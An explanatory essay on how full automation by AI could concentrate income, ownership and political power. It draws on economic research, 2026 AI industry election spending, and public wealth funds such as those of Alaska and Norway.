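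Status goods are scarce by definition. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in 1976 because their value depends on how few other people have them. No machine can put more than a tenth of students in the top tenth of schools. In the example, each of the ten goes from earning 6.5 times as much as each of the ninety to earning 55 times as much, so the ten would outbid the ninety for nearly all such goods. Losing a front-row seat is a small harm, but a place at a good school can decide a child's prospects.

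Human services differ from cheap goods because their price is someone's pay. A person who sells an hour of care and buys an hour of care breaks even, however high the price goes. Trammell still expects labor's share of income to fall, even if richer people want more human services.

### When competition passes the gains to buyers

A company whose costs fall by 90 percent doesn't have to cut its prices unless a rival would otherwise take its customers.

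*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024; journal version 2025) compares the market for large AI models to Bertrand competition, where companies selling interchangeable products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer. The market resembled this in late 2024. Sixteen companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and in blind comparisons users preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58 percent of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92 percent in under twenty months.

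The same cost structure could end the competition, because training a model is expensive but running it is fairly cheap. Suppose training costs $10 billion and serving a customer costs $20 a year. To recover the training cost in one year, a company must charge each customer $120 if it has 100 million customers, but only $30 if it has a billion. If two companies push the price down to $20, neither recovers its training cost, and one may eventually leave the market. Korinek and Vipra therefore think the market may tend toward concentration. They also worry about tipping, in which one company's lead reinforces itself, and about companies that own several stages of production.

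Buyers have benefited from falling AI prices so far. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, fastest for the cheapest models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. This second measure is a better guide for buyers because newer models may use more tokens on a task.

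Rivals can hold prices down even if few customers buy from them. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent. Woolf (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that without the cut, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek would have been better value. Yet only 3.6 percent of businesses that use the spending platform Ramp pay for Chinese or open-source models, according to *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026).

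In Ramp's data, American businesses also paid 68 cents per million tokens in September, down from $1.15 in March, partly because they moved to simpler models. Anthropic was charging 90 cents and OpenAI 48. Ramp's chief economist concluded that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power", though its edge was shrinking.

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence on how much an AI company keeps. Its adjusted operating profit, which leaves out employees' share awards and some other costs, was 10 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 11 percent for the third quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss for that quarter by standard accounting. These margins are modest for a company then expected to be valued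 at $1.8 to $2 trillion, more than 500 times its yearly adjusted profit. Investors at that price were betting on enormous growth, or on Anthropic keeping far more of the value it creates than Nordhaus's innovators did.

Anthropic spent about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third, so much of what its customers pay goes to suppliers. A few companies supply that computing, and Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-center AI chips in early 2024. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, cautions that a large market share doesn't prove market power, because an efficient company can win customers fairly. But the structure of the supply chain determines where market power can arise, and fierce competition among AI developers does little for buyers if a supplier can charge every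 developer more. Token prices fell in 2026 while the cost of renting AI chips rose, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026).

### Poverty and dependence

A household that can buy 1.27 times as much is better off, however rich the owners of the robots become. But people who can afford what they need may still depend on the owners' consent to get it. A household living comfortably on free AI services and a monthly payment may lose everything if the providers change their minds, whereas a poor farmer who lives off a few acres may need nobody's permission to eat.

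Some thinkers object to poverty but not to inequality. In *Reducing Poverty, Not Inequality* (1999), the economist Martin Feldstein imagined a magic bird giving $1,000 to each reader of the magazine he was writing for. Inequality would rise, because most of the readers were already well off, but Feldstein saw nothing wrong with that since nobody would be worse off. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, not how much others have. Neither was writing about people who live on the output of machines that others own, but by their reasoning, a guaranteed decent standard of living would resolve most of the worry about who owns the robots.

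Meade disagreed in the same 1964 book that estimated who owned British property. He thought unequal property meant unequal power and status even if taxes and transfers kept incomes fairly equal. Someone with savings can turn down a bad job, while someone without them has to keep satisfying an employer or a public authority. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes a more general argument in *Republicanism* (1997). A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time.

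People already depend on strangers for food and electricity, but the companies that supply these also depend on people as workers and customers. After full automation, the owners could do without everyone else's labor, and they would gain nothing from customers who had no income.

Competition lowers prices and also reduces this dependence, because a customer who can switch sellers doesn't need the goodwill of any one of them. Owning a copy of the technology reduces it further. Anyone can download an open model and run it, as Korinek and Vipra note, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the performance of the best AI models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. A person with such a model and a computer owns a little capital that no company can easily take away. They would still need land, energy and robots to turn it into food or shelter.

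## Does concentrated ownership become political power over AI rules?

People without capital could live well in an automated economy if a law taxed owners and shared out the proceeds. Concentrated ownership could make such a law harder to pass. Owners can spend money on elections and lobbying, and they may control systems that governments can't do without. Workers whose labor nobody needs can't gain leverage by striking, and a government that no longer depends on taxes from wages has less reason to listen to them.

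These effects don't depend on capital's share of income. Trammell and Patel think highly concentrated ownership of capital would concentrate political and military power to a worrying degree, even if it added little to income inequality.

### Whose preferences become policy

The best-known test of whether the rich get the policies they want is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Gilens and Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favored a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median and the 90th percentile of income, using the latter to represent the economic elite. They also counted how many powerful interest groups were for and against the change, then checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

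The median American's opinion predicted policy fairly well on its own. But when Gilens and Page put the median American, the affluent and interest groups into one model, the median American's opinion had an effect close to zero, while the other two kept large effects. The government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45 percent of the time when four in five did. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". Median and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, so a government that follows the affluent will often do what the median citizen wants by coincidence.

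Critics used the same data to reach a milder conclusion. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the middle class and of the rich agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) argued that the original method tends to understate the influence of average citizens because their opinions are so similar to those of the elite.

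Counting which side won also has a weakness, because it treats 51 percent support in one group and 49 percent in the other as a real disagreement, though the groups barely differ. There is decent evidence that affluent opinion predicts policy better than average opinion does, but poor evidence that average opinion has no influence.

Neither side measured the people who own AI companies. The elite in the data began at an income of about $146,000 in 2012, which a successful dentist could earn. The data also end in 2002, eight years before the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision opened the way to unlimited election spending by corporations and rich individuals.

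The result that applies best to AI is that the government adopted fewer than half of the proposed changes even when most people wanted them, which gives an advantage to anyone who wants to keep things as they are. That advantage would favor concentrated ownership, because it would continue without new laws, while sharing the gains from AI would require them.

The effect of money on individual politicians is easier to test. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three quarters of the results, donations had no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. Legislators mostly voted in line with their party, their beliefs and their voters' preferences.

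Donations do seem to buy attention. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political group requested meetings with 191 congressional offices, and a randomly chosen subset learned that the people attending were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet with the group when they knew this. Because the choice of offices was random, knowing about the donations must have caused the difference. Meeting officials doesn't necessarily change laws, but on a technical subject such as AI, where few legislators have firm views, those who get meetings may have more influence than usual.

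### Does inequality weaken democracy itself?

Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, asked whether inequality makes democracy itself less secure, using data on 92 countries from 1995 to 2020. They defined erosion as an elected leader weakening both the checks from courts and legislatures and the checks from voters, the press and civil society. They found 23 such episodes in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

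Their simplest model predicts erosion from one number, the Gini coefficient of income after taxes and transfers, on a scale from 0 to 100:

> log odds of erosion in a given year = −4.934 + 0.067 × Gini

Each extra Gini point raises the odds by about 7 percent. The predicted risk is 4 percent for Sweden (Gini 26.4), 8.4 percent for the United States (38.4), and 31 percent for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data.

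The link between inequality and democratic erosion held in more than 100 versions of the model. It held when Rau and Stokes accounted for national income and political polarization, and when they compared each country only with itself over time. The top 1 percent's share of wealth predicted erosion slightly better than income inequality did. Old democracies were no safer from it than young ones, although they had been much safer from military coups in earlier decades.

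Twenty-three episodes is a small sample, and the measures rely on experts' judgments of things like judicial independence. Schechtl (2025) calls wider research on inequality and democratic erosion inconclusive, partly because most studies compare countries and look at income instead of wealth. Rau and Stokes do examine wealth, but comparisons between countries can always miss another difference that causes both inequality and erosion.

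In the hundred-person economy with two classes, automation raised the Gini from 32 to 76. According to the formula, that increase would raise the yearly risk of erosion from 6 percent to 54 percent. The 54 percent figure is not a usable forecast, because the highest income Gini on record is 63 and nobody knows whether the pattern continues beyond it. But without redistribution, the more extreme abundance forecasts imply more inequality than any democracy has experienced.

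Rau and Stokes think inequality makes many people feel left behind, which polarizes politics and lowers trust in courts and elections. Ambitious leaders then win votes by attacking those institutions. This explanation also differs from the usual story, in which the rich buy the state. Some of these leaders redistribute once in power. Incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, and even right-wing leaders such as Viktor Orbán in Hungary have favored more generous spending than their pro-business rivals. A leader with few checks on his power could protect the owners of robots or take the robots away from them, so weakening democratic institutions doesn't reliably serve the owners.

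### When nobody needs workers

Daron Acemoglu, whose work on automation appeared earlier, and the political scientist James Robinson have an influential theory of why elites ever agreed to share power. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), they imagine a rich minority that governs a poor majority. Suppose a revolution would destroy a fraction μ of the economy and let the poor divide the rest. If the rich receive a share θ of income, the poor now have 1 − θ and would have 1 − μ after a revolution. Revolution therefore pays when:

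> θ > μ

The rich can respond by promising to redistribute, but the poor have reason to doubt the promise. Unrest is hard to organize and soon passes, and the rich can break the promise once it does. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable because it gives them a lasting say over taxes. The rich will choose this over repression if repression would leave them worse off.

Automation would give the poor more reason to revolt, but it might also make repression much easier. In the two-class economy, the ten owners' share of income rises from 42 to 86 percent, so the poor would gain from revolution even if it destroyed four fifths of output. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, but Trammell and Patel concede that a ruler with an obedient robotic army could suppress a revolution without any popular support.

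There is some evidence that threats of this kind won reforms. Aidt and Franck (2015) found in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* that constituencies near the Swing riots of 1830 elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the following year, but the laborers did not get the vote. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) offer a rival explanation in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* They argue that part of the elite wanted a wider electorate because it would push politicians to spend on public services such as sanitation instead of on favors for a few. That motive doesn't depend on fear of workers, so it could survive automation.

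Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, applied an economic explanation of democracy to AI in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). Democracies have been rare for most of the history of states and became common only in the last two centuries. If they spread because industry made large numbers of workers valuable and easy to organize, they could become rare again once machines do the work. The argument is weaker if democracy spread because of ideas or the military victories of democratic countries.

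Two works from 2025 extend the argument to peacetime politics. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people mainly because people produce things. States pay for schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. When AI earns a better return than people do, that motive disappears, even if nobody in power wishes anyone harm. The title refers to the resource curse, the theory that oil-rich governments can ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes.

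*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues) describes a slower process. Economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, soldiers, officials and taxpayers. As AI takes over these roles one by one, voters could lose influence even if elections continue. Losses of influence in the economy and in politics would reinforce each other. For example, companies that earn more from AI could press for rules that let them replace more people, who would then have less money to oppose those rules.

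The tax part of the argument has a real basis. Payroll taxes provide about 35 percent of US federal revenue, and individual income taxes, which fall mostly on wages, provide about half. The government would lose revenue if wages collapsed. If it taxed capital instead, it would depend on far fewer people, who could bargain with it more easily than millions of employees can.

But the evidence for the resource curse is weaker than its name suggests. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that earlier studies compared oil-rich countries with different, oil-poor ones, although many oil states may have been authoritarian for other reasons. When they followed individual countries over long periods, some from 1800 onward, they found that greater reliance on resources did not lead to authoritarian rule. In many versions of the test, it was associated with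 slightly more democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the pattern changed around the 1970s. Foreign companies kept most of the income from oil until many governments nationalized the industry, after which oil did seem to make dictatorships last longer. If this is right, the danger comes when rulers themselves collect the income. Privately owned AI companies would resemble the earlier period, and state-owned AI the later one. Public ownership would therefore need strong limits on what rulers could do with the money. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has managed this.

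Trammell and Patel accept that full automation could take away workers' economic power, but they don't think this must end democracy. They argue that people can have power by being necessary for production or by being able to cause destruction, and that destructive ability may stay widely spread after people are no longer needed for production. They compare political power to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work but which people can now maintain by going to the gym. A society without work could likewise find deliberate ways to keep power widely shared.

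The Swing riots support part of this reply. The rioters' winter labor was already losing its value, and they frightened voters by burning barns rather than by refusing to work. But the threat of violence is an uncomfortable basis for democracy. The same section of Trammell and Patel's essay mentions engineered viruses, and a population that can threaten its rulers with them can also threaten itself. A government might also use AI surveillance to find troublemakers before they act. Trammell and Patel say only that a stable arrangement "should be possible with some imagination" and warn against assuming it will happen by default.

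Their narrower claim, that sharing income should become easier as long as democracy lasts, is more persuasive. Governments now hesitate to tax high earners heavily because they want people to work hard and start companies, and this reason disappears when machines do both. Voters also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

### Who controls the companies

Political influence depends on who decides what a company does, and that can be a much smaller group than its shareholders. Meta, for example, has ordinary shares with one vote each and a second class with ten votes each. A founder who owns 13 percent of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, has:

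> (10 × 0.13) ÷ (10 × 0.13 + 0.87) = 60 percent of the votes

Mark Zuckerberg is in roughly this position at Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through a similar arrangement. According to filings from before SpaceX bought xAI, Musk held about 42 percent of SpaceX's equity and 79 percent of its votes. In contrast, shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia carry one vote each, and no one person controls any of the three.

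OpenAI and Anthropic gave control to bodies that are supposed to look beyond profit. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit foundation appoints the for-profit company's board, although it received only about a quarter of the shares. In 2023, Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and gain the power to choose a majority of its directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

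Formal control can also fail. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days. Nearly all of the company's employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. The threat worked because OpenAI was worth little without them. If AI systems did most of the research, a board or a founder would have less to fear from a threat like this.

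For most people who own AI companies through an index fund, a fund manager casts the votes. Spreading shares more widely would therefore spread the income but not control, unless the votes came with the shares. ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, an opinion piece by an advocate of employee and community ownership, similarly argues that basic income and centralized public funds would leave concentrated power unchecked and most people dependent on modest payouts from above.

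### When a government depends on a company

An owner who controls something a government needs can influence that government without spending anything on politics. The clearest case so far came in September 2022, when Ukraine wanted SpaceX's Starlink internet service to work near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships and Musk refused to switch it on there. Ukraine's forces had no comparable service, so his decision limited what they could do in the war.

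A dispute over AI in early 2026 went differently. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. The government could drop Anthropic because it had other suppliers.

The government also has powers that no customer has. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, despite its enormous financial backing, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the government's new approach as a de facto licensing system, although the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

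These are only a few episodes, but they suggest that dependence gives owners power mainly when a government has no alternative. Competition between AI companies protects governments just as it protects households. Korinek and Vipra worry about the market's tendency toward concentration because of its effect on prices, but concentration would also weaken this protection for governments.

The June episode also offers little reassurance to people who worry about who gains from AI. Officials showed that they could stop a release, but this did not change who owned the shares or received the profits. They also acted through export controls rather than a law that elected representatives had debated. A government strong enough to overrule the owners could still share their interests.

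### What AI money bought in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 congressional elections were the first large test of political spending by the AI industry. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations to super PACs and nonprofits from AI companies, their executives and their investors. The center campaigns for limits on political money and sees the donations as an attempt to buy policy. Although large for politics, the sum is small relative to the donors' wealth, at about 0.02 percent of the value of a single trillion-dollar company.

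The money did not all push in one direction. *The AI factions*, a guide by Gage (2026), whose institute is an advocacy group, describes three camps that spent heavily:

| Groups | Main donors | Aim | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | One federal law that overrides state rules, with light regulation | Lost all three competitive races |
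| Public First | Amodei and other Anthropic staff; Anthropic funds an affiliated nonprofit | Binding safety rules for the most advanced AI | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

According to Gage, super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million. The camp that wants light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and the other two camps together spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats.

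Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts this as the only competitive race the network entered, while Gage counts three. The counts may differ partly because the network's money in one of the other two races, in North Carolina, went to the primary.

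The most expensive fight was the congressional primary of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and he lost even though Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautions against reading this as a simple victory for the industry, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

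Most of the other losses are weak evidence of what money can do. Democrats won by large margins across the country, flipping more than 40 House seats, so groups that opposed Republicans would have looked successful whatever they spent. Gage makes this point about the ten defeated candidates. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But most of the money on the losing side came from the crypto industry, which spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone.

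Winning close races may not have been the main purpose either. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in official filings up to late October that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White describes crypto groups doing the same, giving fairly small sums to near-certain winners to earn loyalty and improve their win rates. If donations mainly buy access, as Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests, spending on safe seats makes sense. The winners' votes on AI bills will be a better test of this spending than the election results.

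The spending also produced a backlash. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found that candidates or their allies in 136 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against large technology companies, so it has an interest in presenting this as a winning message. Voters rejected the industry more directly in local ballots on data centers, where it lost 40 of 41 measures. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

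AI's influence on votes for Congress is less clear. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, but Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest that AI affected votes through other issues, including a feeling that the government serves wealthy interests. If so, the industry's wealth was part of what voters disliked.

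### Owners who want regulation

Public First's money may be partly self-interested, and Leading the Future's partly public-spirited. Public First's affiliated nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic (2026) later brought its own gifts to $40 million, on condition that none of it could go toward electing candidates. That condition limits what the gifts can pay for directly, but money for public education also helps a movement that has separate committees for elections.

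Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the draft, organizations that test AI models would need no license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported that month, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

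A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules it can easily meet. It may also understand the technology better than legislators do, which is a good reason both to listen to it and to check its work. The leak let outsiders read and criticize the draft, but most lobbying never gets that kind of scrutiny. Spending on federal lobbying by all industries passed $5 billion in 2025, according to ImpactAlpha, about 70 times what the AI super PACs spent on the midterms.

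As Gage describes their aims, the two large networks disagree over safety rules and the powers of states, but neither aims to change who owns AI companies. The groups in the third row of the table come closer, because they think the main problem is who controls AI, but they had less money behind them than the companies' founders and investors could provide.

Hashim expected a strong AI law to be much more likely after the elections. Democrats might hold as many as 56 Senate seats, and with 56 they would need only four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Members of both parties also now had less reason to fear the industry's money. He predicted mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models. The president would still have to sign such a law, and even if he did, a law that makes models safer could leave the distribution of income unchanged.

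### How ownership could protect itself

Concentrated ownership would sustain itself if owners used their influence to win weaker rules and lower taxes, and the savings then increased their share of capital. The evidence is good for some steps in this process and limited for others.

Lower taxes on the rich seem to concentrate wealth. *Sources of US Wealth Inequality* (Hubmer, Krusell and Smith, 2021) uses a model of the American economy to compare possible causes of the rise in wealth inequality since the late 1970s. It finds that the largest was the decline in how steeply taxes rise with income, and that wider pay gaps and the fall in labor's share of income explain far less. If the recent gap in wealth growth rates continued, the top 1 percent would own half of American wealth in the early 2080s. If tax cuts widened that gap by one percentage point a year, the top 1 percent would own half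 in the late 2050s.

It is harder to show that owners' political influence lowers their taxes. The Tech Oversight Project points to a 2025 budget law that gave technology companies research tax breaks they had spent years lobbying for. But companies in many other industries also wanted these breaks, and some economists favor the breaks because they encourage research.

Trammell and Patel argue that owners of capital can get low taxes without lobbying or political donations, because they can invest somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country and capital earns 5 percent a year, the investor will have twice as much capital there as in the country that raised its tax after about a decade. If capital earns 100 percent, it takes less than a year. Full automation would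 strengthen the threat to leave, because returns could be higher and robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers.

The part of the loop that matters most for the abundance forecasts has the least evidence. American voters in 2026 could defeat the industry's candidates, but most of those voters had jobs with employers who needed them and paid taxes on their wages. No country has combined free elections with an economy in which most people's work is worth almost nothing, so theories about what would happen to voters' power in such a country are untested.

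## Can ownership be spread, and what happened where it was tried?

A government that wants most people to share in automated production can tax the owners of capital and pay out the proceeds, or it can make more people owners. In any single year, the two can have the same effect. After the robots arrive in the hundred-person economy, capital earns 95,000 a year. A 25 percent tax on that income, paid out equally, gives each person 237.5, and so does a public fund that owns 25 percent of the capital and pays out everything it earns. Over time the results differ, depending on whether people can sell their stakes, whether a later government can repeal the policy, and whether private capital outgrows the shared portion.

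### What a public fund would pay

Suppose a fund takes the same fraction of everyone's capital in the two-class version of that economy and pays all its income out equally.

| After the robots | No fund | Fund owns 10% | Fund owns 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to each person | 0 | 95 | 475 |
| Each of the ninety (the median) | 155.6 | 240 | 577.8 |
| Each of the ten | 8,600 | 7,840 | 4,800 |
| Someone with no other capital | 50 | 145 | 525 |
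| Median income ÷ mean income | 16% | 24% | 58% |

Before the robots, the same funds would have paid only 4 and 20 per person. Output rises tenfold, but the payment rises almost 24-fold because capital's share of income also grows. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) therefore calls public ownership a form of insurance. It pays little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if AI makes labor nearly worthless, which is when people need the money.

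If a government fixed a cash transfer at 237.5 and the economy then grew by 18 percent a year, the transfer would fall from 24 percent of mean income to less than 5 percent within a decade. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey published in September, therefore recommend tying any basic income to capital income. They note that capital owners would have a reason to lobby against this.

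A fund's share of capital can also shrink if it pays out everything it earns. If capital earns 10 percent a year and private owners reinvest half of that, their capital grows by 5 percent a year while the fund's stays the same size. A fund that began with half of all capital would own 27 percent after 20 years. To keep its half, it would also have to reinvest half its earnings, which would cut the payment from 475 to 237.5.

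### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has run the longest experiment with a citizens' dividend. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests in stocks, bonds and property. Since 1982 nearly every resident, including children, has received an equal yearly payment. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont cites the program as a model in the findings of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which list dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

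The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which then bought more than three times as much. The fund held over $80 billion in 2025, or more than $100,000 per resident, so the dividend lost value because of politics rather than a shortage of money. Legislators followed a formula until 2016, when the governor vetoed about half of the payment to help close a budget gap. A year later, the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend needs a vote every year, like other spending. Alaskans still own the fund together, but their dividend is no more secure than a welfare payment and competes for money with schools and roads in a state that has no income tax.

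The dividend doesn't seem to have made people stop working. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. They found no effect on overall employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. They attribute this to some people working less while others found jobs in the shops and services where Alaskans spent the money. The result is reassuring about payments of one or two thousand dollars a year, but it can't show what people would do with a full income.

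Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and puts the state's oil income into a fund that invests only abroad. The fund was worth about $2 trillion in late 2025, or roughly $350,000 per Norwegian, and owned about 1.5 percent of the shares of the world's listed companies. More than half of its value came from investment returns. The fund pays no dividends to individuals. Under a guideline with broad support in parliament, the government spends about 3 percent of the fund a year, which covers around a quarter of the national budget.

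Norway's fund has lasted because the country already had a trusted civil service, and because the spending guideline leaves the capital intact. The fund shares income through hospitals, schools and pensions, but private wealth is still unequal, with the richest tenth of households holding about half of it. Both Norway and Alaska began with oil under public land or seabed, which the state could claim without taking it from anyone, whereas AI companies already have owners.

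### Shares for employees

Employee ownership spreads capital without involving the state. About 15 million Americans take part in employee stock ownership plans, trusts that hold shares in a company for its workers' retirement. A 2016 review by O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, which combined results for more than 50,000 firms, found that companies with employee ownership perform slightly better, though successful firms may be more likely to share ownership.

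These plans make a worker's job and savings depend on the same company. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its employees had about 60 percent of their retirement accounts in its shares. Employees of United Airlines accepted pay cuts in 1994 in return for 55 percent of the company, which went bankrupt eight years later.

France requires larger firms to share part of their unusually high profits with workers. Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar (2023) found in *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms* that when the government extended this rule to firms with 50 to 100 employees, labor's share of income in those firms rose by 1.8 percentage points, and investment and productivity didn't fall. But neither profit-sharing nor employee ownership helps people without an employer, and a fully automated company would have almost no employees.

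### Vouchers in Russia and Czechoslovakia

The largest attempts to give everyone an equal stake in a country's industry came after communism fell. From October 1992 almost every Russian, about 148 million people, could pay 25 rubles for a voucher and exchange it for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund, or sell it.

Many Russians sold their vouchers immediately. Prices were rising by more than 2,000 percent that year, families needed cash, and few people could judge what a factory was worth. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, economists who advised the Russian government, calculated that at voucher auction prices, all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion, or about $80 per citizen. Most companies chose a scheme that let their managers and workers buy 51 percent, and managers then bought out workers or controlled how they voted. Some of the largest fortunes came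 from a different program. In 1995 the government pledged stakes in major oil and metal companies as security for bank loans that it never repaid, and the bankers acquired the stakes cheaply.

Czechoslovakia began a simpler scheme in 1992. Any adult could pay about a week's wages for a book of 1,000 points and bid with them for shares. Investment funds advertised heavily and collected around 70 percent of the points in the first round. The best-known group, Harvard Capital and Consulting, which had no connection with Harvard University, promised a tenfold return within a year. The government had deliberately kept regulation light, and managers of several funds moved assets into their own companies, which Czechs called "tunneling". Small shareholders often ended up with little.

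Ownership became concentrated partly through sales and partly through looting, which call for different remedies. Better courts and disclosure rules would have limited the looting. Sales would have concentrated ownership even in an honest market, because people who need money sell to people who have it. If the hundred people start with equal shares, and each year the ninety sell a twentieth of their remaining shares to the other ten, the ninety's stake falls from 90 percent to 19 percent after 30 years.

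Growiec and colleagues conclude that citizens' stakes in capital should not be transferable. This would keep ownership spread out, as in Alaska, where residents have no shares to sell, but people couldn't use their stake to buy a house or start a business. A stake that people can neither sell nor vote is also close to a transfer payment, with the advantage that its value rises with the capital.

### The proposals of 2026

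OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. According to the terms quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, invest in both AI companies and the firms that use AI, and might pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not say how large the fund would be and left it to policymakers and AI companies to decide how to finance it. Altman's 2021 plan for a yearly levy paid in shares was much more specific. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and reports more than 400 responses by June.

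In July, Altman was floating the idea that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to a U.S. fund, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026).

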